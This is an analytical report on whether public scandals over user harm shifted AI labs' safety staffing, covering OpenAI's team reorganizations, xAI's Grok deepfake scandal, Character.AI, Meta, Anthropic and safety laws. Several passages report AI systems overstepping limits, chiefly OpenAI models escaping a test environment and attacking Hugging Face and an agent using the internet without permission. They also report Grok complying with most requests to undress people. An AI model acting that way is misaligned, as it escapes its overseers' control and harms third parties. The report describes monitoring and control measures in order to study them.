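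Solomon said that in a video call the following week, Altman agreed to apply the new standards to cases that OpenAI had already flagged and to report any that met them. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. This further commitment would require even more staff time, because experienced reviewers would have to reread old conversations while new ones kept arriving. The minister also said that OpenAI would produce a report on its new detection systems, which he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine.

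David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the letter "cold comfort." He argued that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when they face no apparent consequences for missing them (Osman 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). According to DW, OpenAI told reporters that it had created a direct channel to the police, as it had promised. One or two people could probably run such a channel.

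None of this work required many alignment researchers. Teaching ChatGPT to calm a violent user might need some of their skills, but neither O'Leary nor the reporters who covered the case described any staff being moved from alignment.

### The lawsuits over who made the decision

Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI in April 2026. On September 2, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a new allegation in these complaints about safety staff. The plaintiffs allege that the Intelligence and Investigations team judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended telling the police, and that the company's global affairs team overruled it. Chris Lehane leads the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships.

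In one complaint, the plaintiffs make the claim against Lehane "on information and belief," meaning that they think it is true but don't have direct knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon also denied that political or public relations considerations play any part in such decisions.

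If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have doubled its investigations team without changing the outcome. Investigators' authority matters as much as their number, and a headcount doesn't measure it. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said in his reply that the investigators and the legal department both reported to him at the time. A count limited to research or safety departments could therefore have missed the investigators, even though their work was central to trust and safety.

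More evidence may emerge, but OpenAI is contesting some requests for it. In October, the company asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In early December, a California judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help outsiders judge how serious the threat looked, but establishing who overruled whom would take internal messages or testimony.

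### xAI after the Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of X found they could use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to "undress" people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

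xAI had very few people to deal with this. Its AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, as Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, and its main job was to prevent major harms such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons. Three senior employees then announced their departures in early December. According to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, they were the head of product safety, the leader of the team for safety in post-training and reasoning, and the person in charge of training Grok's personality and behavior.

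X had its own safety staff, but they had little or no control over what Grok posted. They had repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal material, and they struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. In November, X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

xAI chose to have too few safety staff. It employed hundreds of "AI tutors" to label Grok's answers to train the model. Employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that the company had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025, xAI had dropped that advice. One worker who labeled images estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone.

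xAI's first responses were changes to its software. It limited image generation to paying customers, and on January 14, 2026, it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Washington Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

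But xAI also tried to add people to its AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs, including a manager to handle requests from law enforcement and a technical role building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Engineers are useful for this work because platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by comparing each image with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly generated image has no match.

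This is the clearest case of a scandal leading a lab to look for user protection staff, because the company had ignored similar warnings before the publicity. It is weaker evidence that this staff grew, since some of the jobs may have replaced people who left in December, and nobody outside the company knows how many it filled. xAI was still recruiting after SpaceX bought it and it became SpaceXSI, the name on an advertisement for a *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* to review cases and label data. The advertisement describes part of this moderation work as reinforcing the company's "ethical alignment," so a search for the word "alignment" would have put the job in the wrong category.

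The new jobs could also have changed what xAI's safety team did. If a team of three that worked mostly on severe misuse, such as cyberweapons, hired six people for child safety, severe misuse would fall to about a third of its work, even if nobody changed jobs. xAI had very few alignment researchers, and there is no sign that it moved any of them to work on images.

Other evidence suggests that safety did not become a priority. On February 11, Musk reorganized xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and software run by digital agents. He told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The Decoder reported that a former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company." That is probably an exaggeration, since xAI had at least a few safety staff, but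 other former employees gave similar accounts. In June, Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

xAI also had less reason than OpenAI to fear losing customers. Average daily downloads of Grok between January 1 and 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Offensive content put off social media companies' advertisers, but at xAI the scandal seems to have helped advertise the product.

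The legal pressure has lasted longer. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries over the images. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind competitors, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). A company spokesperson replied that abusers had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them, as Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. In another lawsuit, which concerns staff more directly, former engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired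 for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

### Meta and Character.AI

Character.AI came under pressure earlier than OpenAI. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI then announced that over the previous six months it had hired a head of trust and safety, a head of content policy, and more engineers to support safety. It made these hires after Setzer's death that February but before the public learned of it, so press coverage of the case can't have caused them.

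Character.AI reported to eSafety that it had 37 trust and safety staff by September 2025. Nobody has published a comparable count from before the lawsuit, so it is unclear how much the team had grown. That October, when the company announced its restrictions on open-ended chat for teenagers, it also said it would fund a separate nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab. Any safety jobs the nonprofit creates would not appear in the company's headcount.

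In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages and said later that month that it was training its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. It gave no staffing figure for these changes, and with tens of thousands of employees, it could have made them without hiring anyone.

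The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covered all four companies, but they responded quite differently. OpenAI retrained its model with help from clinicians, Character.AI excluded teenagers from its main feature, and Meta rewrote its rules. xAI, which had the smallest known safety team, recruited most visibly, but it did so after a different scandal. A burst of job advertisements may reflect a company's lack of preparation more than its concern about the problem.

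There is no evidence that Meta or Character.AI moved alignment researchers to work on protecting minors. Character.AI probably had few alignment researchers. Meta had a much larger research staff, so it could have reassigned people without outsiders noticing.

### When product goals won

In October 2025, the busiest month of OpenAI's response to self-harm, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. OpenAI planned to ask its new advisory council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but only after Altman had announced the decision.

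That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition from rivals. He told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore trying to make the chatbot safer for people who depended on it while also asking staff to get more people to use it every day.

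Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement to The Wall Street Journal, which Gizmodo quoted in *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI denied that her dismissal was related to issues she had raised, according to TechSpot.

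Outsiders can't determine which account is right, and the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation. But even if OpenAI's account is right, the company lost a senior opponent of the adult mode while it faced several lawsuits over users' mental health, and it was still planning the feature when her dismissal became public. She worked on policy for current products, so the case isn't direct evidence about alignment staff. But it weakens the argument that public attention automatically gives user protection teams more influence.

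Competition may also explain changes that look like the effect of a scandal. Current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had shifted resources from exploratory research to improving ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Several people had recently left partly because of disagreements over resources, but the article doesn't specify whether Vallone, who had also recently left, was one of them.

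"Exploratory research" could include alignment experiments or have nothing to do with safety. If alignment researchers did lose computing power during those months, a race with Google to build a better chatbot would explain it at least as well as the lawsuits. The two causes are hard to separate because both create work for the people who train ChatGPT. A researcher assigned to the default model in October 2025 might have worked on making it both safer for suicidal teenagers and more appealing to users in general.

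## Reorganizations of alignment and catastrophic-risk teams

Outsiders rarely hear when a lab moves one researcher to another project, but closing a whole team is harder to hide. OpenAI has closed or rearranged several teams since 2023, and the dates provide a rough test of crowding out. If scandals over user harm drew people away from alignment research, these teams should have closed after the scandals. Most of the scandals came in 2025 and 2026, but two of the best-known closures happened in 2024.

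| OpenAI team | When it closed or changed | Prominent in the news at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | 2023 | Extinction | Three new teams replaced it |
| Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI's treatment of its own staff | Its work went to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Departures from OpenAI and its plans to become a for-profit | Other teams absorbed it |
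| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Self-harm and sexual deepfakes | Its seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026 | Agents acting outside their instructions | Disputed |

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, weeks after researchers and lab leaders publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The team looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI pledged it a fifth of the company's computing power. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team's job was to prevent "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction."

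The timing fits the theory that labs assign safety staff to the harms that get public attention. But some people at OpenAI had worried about extinction long before 2023, so the publicity may have affected the size of the pledge more than the decision to do the work.

OpenAI closed its separate trust and safety division, which worked on protecting users, in 2023. Dave Willner, who led it, stepped down in July, and OpenAI eventually gave up looking for a successor. It replaced the division with three teams called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report in The Information. Two of the three teams dealt mainly with future or catastrophic dangers.

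Much of the division's work evidently continued after its name disappeared, although the change looks like what critics of extinction talk feared, with present harms getting less attention than distant ones. Safety Systems took over the safe deployment of models, and in early 2025 OpenAI still had an investigations team looking for fraud and child exploitation.

The computing pledge became notorious because OpenAI apparently didn't keep it. The New Yorker reported that Superalignment received only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. The shortfall was already public in May 2024, when Goldman (2024) listed it among the company's recent troubles in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*.

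Comparing 20% with 1% or 2% exaggerates the gap somewhat, because OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not of everything it would later own. Suppose it had 100 units in July 2023 and 200 by the following May. The pledge would amount to 20 units, and a team that received 1% to 2% of the new total would have had two to four units, a tenth to a fifth of the promised amount. If OpenAI had meant to increase the team's share gradually over the pledge's four years, the shortfall after ten months would be smaller still. But OpenAI gave the team the oldest hardware, which doesn't suggest that the team was a priority.

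Counting staff would not have revealed any of this. The team had well-known leaders and published research, so it wasn't a pure case of decoupling, but it had far fewer resources than the announcement implied.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved their team and said it was integrating the members more deeply into its research. Leike complained on leaving that safety had lost out to "shiny products." The press was then preoccupied with OpenAI's own conduct. Leaks described its aggressive treatment of former employees, and the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. Self-harm by chatbot users wasn't yet a prominent issue.

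OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee that month to advise its board on critical decisions. Its original members included five senior employees. Three of them had left the company or moved to other work by April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The committee may influence whether a model is judged ready for release, but it doesn't run alignment experiments, so it was a poor substitute for Superalignment.

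### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI, which was closer to policy than to laboratory research. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 and announced that other teams would absorb the group, according to the forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. The first prominent lawsuit over a teenager's suicide was filed that same month, but against Character.AI. It's very unlikely that OpenAI closed a policy team in response.

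OpenAI had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier, on the day its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team that promoted the company's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, which sounds like internal advocacy. But OpenAI said the aim was AI that is "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (quoted in Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), which could describe alignment research.

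By February 2026 OpenAI had moved all seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. A spokesperson called it a routine reorganization. Achiam left the company that summer.

This is the only closure whose timing clearly fits the idea that work on user harm crowded out other safety work. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over suicides at the time, and xAI's image scandal was in the news. But there is no report that any of the team's seven people moved to user protection, and even if all of them had, they would have made up only about 3.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff that Kolter described in May.

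### Safety teams under a research leader

By mid-2026, the dispute at OpenAI was more about who was in charge of all the teams than about individual teams. Altman had already given up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on raising money and building data centers. Safety then reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of a report in The Information.

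In July, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Zeff, who broke the news for Wired, also reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese. Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

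TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that this was the second such arrangement in less than two years. Critics repeated the familiar objection that safety staff who answer to the people building a product lose the independence to delay it.

The July merger could also be read as giving the alignment side more authority, because Glaese, who was already head of alignment, now also ran the teams that protect users. But she reports to Chen, who is also responsible for making OpenAI's models more capable, and a broader job leaves her less time for alignment. The published accounts of the merger don't describe any change in the number of alignment researchers.

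The merger also doesn't appear to have been a response to the Hugging Face incident. Zeff wrote about misaligned behavior in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released that week, but didn't mention Hugging Face. That would be a strange omission if OpenAI had already disclosed its part in the attack.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and passed responsibility for subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, adding that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom OpenAI was by then calling its head of safety.

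The two outlets that had repeated the story handled the denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for inaccurate information and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) kept the original article below a correction. It pointed out that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that separate leaders now handle separate risks.

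The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. "Disbanded" is misleading if the same people still test models for the same dangers. If they now work in different departments without their own leader, OpenAI's denial is technically defensible but leaves out a lot. TNW reported that nobody seemed to have lost a job, which suggests that catastrophic-risk evaluation was reduced less than the headlines implied.

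The July change looks less abrupt given the team's history. OpenAI set up Preparedness in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, then moved him in July 2024 to what Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* called a "bigger role within the research organization." Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but by April 2025 he had stepped down and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams were already sharing the preparedness work. The company had also consolidated risk decisions in a Safety Advisory Group led by Sandhini Agarwal. In that respect, the arrangement reported in 2026 resembles what OpenAI had described more than a year earlier.

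OpenAI apparently had no dedicated head of preparedness for most of 2025, the year in which self-harm became prominent. Candela stepped down months before the Raine lawsuit. In December, with several wrongful death cases pending, OpenAI advertised the job at $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which was above the top of the salary range it has advertised for alignment science researchers. The timing and the salary suggest that executives were not neglecting catastrophic risk while they dealt with suicides.

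OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he held the job for about five months. He now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, another catastrophic risk. His move took away a manager but didn't obviously reduce the work on future dangers.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI lost someone whose whole job was to compare these dangers with one another. If one group wanted another month to test a model's hacking ability and another wanted the same computers for a biological test, a head of preparedness could choose between them. Jain can too, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work, so she has less attention to give a serious warning.

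### Departures on the user side

OpenAI also lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, whose field is mostly concerned with present harms rather than long-term safety. She left in August 2026 after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

She left eight months after Andrea Vallone and seven months after OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister. Vallone and Beiermeister had both worked on how current products should behave. Agarwal had left in July. These months could look like a retreat from long-term safety or the opposite, depending on whether a list of departures includes only alignment leaders or only people who worked on user protection.

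Losing a single specialist is also hard to compare with closing a team. If Bakalar was the only ethicist, OpenAI lost all of its dedicated ethics staff but perhaps only 0.5% of its safety staff. Other employees may handle the same questions under different titles.

### When loss of control was the visible harm

Events in the summer of 2026 allowed a test of the reverse effect. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which observers called the first real case of loss of control (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Alignment researchers could point to a harm that customers, reporters and members of Congress understood. In September, a resignation at Anthropic brought extinction back to the center of public debate. If labs assign staff to whatever harm is most visible, alignment and monitoring teams should have grown.

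In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, OpenAI wrote, "We redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment." No lab stated so plainly in its responses to user harm that employees had changed jobs.

OpenAI left out nearly all the information needed to measure the change, including how many people moved, which teams they came from, how long the assignment would last and how they were divided among the three subjects. Securing a test environment is mostly work for infrastructure engineers. If 100 people moved and 90 of them rebuilt OpenAI's computer systems, the alignment team would have gained at most 10.

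The transfer may also have been temporary. OpenAI had stopped some of its training, so the engineers who normally ran it had less to do, and the company could reassign them without giving up much. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the statement. OpenAI restarted that run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*, which would have given those engineers a reason to return to their old work.

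Some of the new work is clearly alignment research in the broad sense. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and to stay within their permissions over long tasks. This training corresponds closely to what went wrong in July, much as the retraining of ChatGPT after the suicide lawsuits targeted known failures. A researcher working on how to supervise much more capable systems might not benefit. OpenAI wrote that it still prioritizes general techniques that would work against unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, and that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, but it gave no figures.

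Other tasks look more like trust and safety work. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI says they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so three teams would need 12 or 13. People on call lose less time because they can do other work until an alert arrives, but interruptions still break up long experiments. Attention to loss of control may therefore enlarge alignment teams but leave each researcher less time for research.

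Even if OpenAI added many alignment staff, it would be hard to attribute the increase to public attention. Executives learn something about their own models from an incident, and they would have to respond even if no newspaper covered it. OpenAI also had its findings about Astra as a reason to act. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although it said the incident had shown how urgent they were.

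The suicide lawsuits are easier to interpret because OpenAI had studied emotional dependence before the lawsuits, and its visible work on the subject grew afterwards. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence of danger and the publicity came within days of each other, so their effects are harder to separate.

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent group that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and didn't link the firings to METR or to the incident. Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated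 with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and warned that the firings would discourage others from speaking up.

Three people are a small part of OpenAI's safety staff, and the company may replace them. But two had recent experience with the most serious loss-of-control incident yet, and public concern didn't protect their jobs. If colleagues became less willing to raise problems, as the letter suggests, the effect could be larger than the loss of three people.

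Between October 7 and November 9, OpenAI published posts about detecting misalignment, a tool for stopping AI workloads, new protections for teenagers, and an investigation of covert influence operations, according to its *Safety* news page. These posts cover both kinds of harm, which fits an expansion of safety work better than one kind crowding out the other, but OpenAI could have published them all with its existing staff.

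It is too early to judge the effect of the September surge on hiring, because an alignment researcher who applied in October could easily still be working elsewhere in December. Retention may respond faster. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If he is right, attention could have kept alignment staff in their jobs even if it led to no new hires.

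### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic also had security incidents that summer. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause training of its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. The incidents differed, because Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake and didn't break out of their test environment. Still, two labs facing similar publicity reached opposite conclusions about whether to stop training, which fits Hoffman and Ocasio's argument that organizations attend to the same events differently.

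Anthropic's alignment team has grown partly by hiring researchers from OpenAI. Leike joined after Superalignment closed, and John Schulman, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, followed in August 2024 but left within months. Vallone joined in 2026. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Researchers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic remain in the field, so adding up the team closures at OpenAI overstates how many alignment staff the field has lost.

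Anthropic has also been recruiting for Safeguards, so it seems to have expanded both kinds of work, although it doesn't publish the size of either team. Rapid company-wide growth could explain the expansion without any scandal.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had found complete explanations very difficult, and tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were already helping Anthropic monitor its models.

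Long-term work lost ground to immediate needs without anyone having to leave the alignment side, so a count of interpretability researchers would be the same before and after. The announcement came about three months after the surge of concern about extinction, so public pressure may have played a part, but the technical reasons are enough to explain the change. Faster AI progress is another plausible cause, since research that takes ten years is less useful if dangerous systems may arrive in two.

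Google DeepMind combined its safety work earlier, in February 2024, when it created an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan. The organization covered both present dangers, such as bad medical advice, and the risks of future AGI. That August, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that its AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far in 2024, or about 90% in total. A separate group in the same organization handled safety training for Google's current Gemini models.

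The growth began in the year of the extinction warnings and continued after public attention had moved on. It happened alongside work on current products, which is consistent with expansion. But the team reported its own growth without giving its headcount, and both percentages date from before self-harm by chatbot users became a prominent issue, so they can't show how Google DeepMind divided its staff after that.

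Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew in 2024, while OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff. Both labs faced the same public debate about extinction risk from AI and competed for the same researchers, so differences in leadership and internal politics probably explain more of the gap than public attention does.

### Other reasons for reorganizing

OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2026, at a possible valuation of about $1 trillion. Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company closed Sora, its video app. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI described the Preparedness change as part of a "streamlining process." On this account, safety teams faced the same pressure as any other group whose work didn't directly bring in money.

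The company had commercial reasons to hurry. Its annualized revenue was about $40 billion in August 2026, compared with an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Chen had earlier denied products were displacing research, saying foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Foundational research includes work on making models more capable, so we can't tell from his statement how much alignment research received.

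A share listing could also have the opposite effect and give OpenAI a reason to keep its user protection staff. Investors dislike unresolved legal trouble, and forty-two state attorneys general were investigating the company's advertising, handling of user data and internal policies. Investors might also have asked hard questions about agents that attack other companies.

Many executives with no connection to safety left at the same time, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. A source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*) that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures by August. With that much turnover, a few safety leaders would probably have left even without a conflict over safety. Showing that safety was a particular target would require comparing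 the departure rate among safety leaders with that of other executives.

Chen himself gave a more specific explanation: labs are releasing models faster, and every new model needs testing. Suppose a lab has 12 evaluators who each work 240 days a year. With four releases a year, each model gets 720 days of work. With 12 releases, each gets 240, and the lab would need 36 evaluators to keep giving each model 720. Otherwise it has to test less, automate more or borrow people from alignment research. The Financial Times had already reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its safety practices were still "really rigorous."

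This kind of crowding out would have happened even without a scandal or any harm to users, and it could reduce the time available for both user protection and long-term research.

OpenAI's stated reason for reorganizing is that safety staff do better work alongside the people who build models. Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." A team that sees a model only at the end of development can find problems after the important decisions have been made. TNW also points out that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that no one acts on. The opposing argument is that someone has to be able to stop a release without depending on the goodwill of those who want it.

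The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the first security problems in early July didn't understand the significance of this. The team was close enough to the models to notice the problem, but its warning didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Putting safety staff inside research teams won't solve that unless somebody is also responsible for collecting the warnings.

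Leaders' departures explain the timing of OpenAI's team closures better than any harm in the news does. Trust and safety lost its separate division after Willner stepped down, Superalignment closed when Sutskever and Leike left, and AGI Readiness closed when Brundage left. OpenAI seems to build teams around particular people and break them up when those people leave. In some cases the causation may be reversed, since a leader who has lost an argument over resources has a good reason to leave.

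OpenAI's Preparedness team is the exception: it outlasted Mądry and Candela, and its work has continued without Scandinaro. This may be because OpenAI had published a framework committing it to test for certain dangers before releasing a model, so somebody had to keep doing the tests whoever was in charge.

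## Laws and published safety frameworks: which harms create work that must be staffed

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework voluntarily in 2023 and could have dropped it at any time until January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring the largest labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. Other laws require labs to test for catastrophic risk, report incidents or protect suicidal users. These duties can keep staff in place after a scandal fades, but none of the laws sets a number of staff or requires alignment research.

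### From a legal duty to a job

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. A lab can comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary but much more detailed than the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on these risks, requires every lab to consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

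To assess the risk of biological weapons, a lab writes scenarios in which someone uses its model to make such a weapon. It tests how much the model would help, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Before releasing the model, it has to justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

The Code also says that the team running the tests needs both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, which its members might show through a PhD, a widely used test they designed, or three years of relevant work. A lab therefore couldn't meet this duty by reassigning a few content moderators. The team should have enough computing power, engineering support and colleagues, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. OpenAI's biosafety red-teaming specialist does very similar work.

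Suppose a lab assigns three people to each of the four risks for 20 days. That is 240 working days per model, or about a year of one person's time. A lab with four major releases a year would need four full-time evaluators, and one with 12 releases would need 12. The real number could be lower, because labs may reuse earlier results that still apply. Some of the jobs will be outside the lab, since the Code usually calls for independent evaluators as well.

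The Code comes closest to regulating staffing in its commitment on responsibility and resources. A lab must define who manages systemic risk at each level of the company, and its leaders must ensure those people have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. "Appropriate" is vague, but the AI Office could, for example, use it to question why a lab with a dozen releases has only two evaluators.

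Labs can satisfy part of this commitment by adopting a management structure described in the Code, in which the executive who monitors risk management can't also run research or product development. OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization instead put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety who reports to the chief research officer. This doesn't prove a violation, because OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else and the Code allows other structures.

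Labs had evaluators before any of this became law. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023, before the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The Code may therefore have created few new jobs at the biggest labs. Its main effect is probably to make existing jobs harder to cut, which would matter most when public attention has moved elsewhere.

### Rules on catastrophic risk

The table gives the status of the main rules in December 2026 and the work they create.

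| Rule | Status | Main work for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet duties in force since August 2025 | Testing, risk reports, security, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | Suicide protocols, protections for minors |
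| UK Online Safety Act | Main duties in force since 2025 | Risk assessments, moderation, complaints, child protection |

The first three rules deal mainly with catastrophic risk and apply to only a few companies. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, access models or order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

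SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The law (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation) defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

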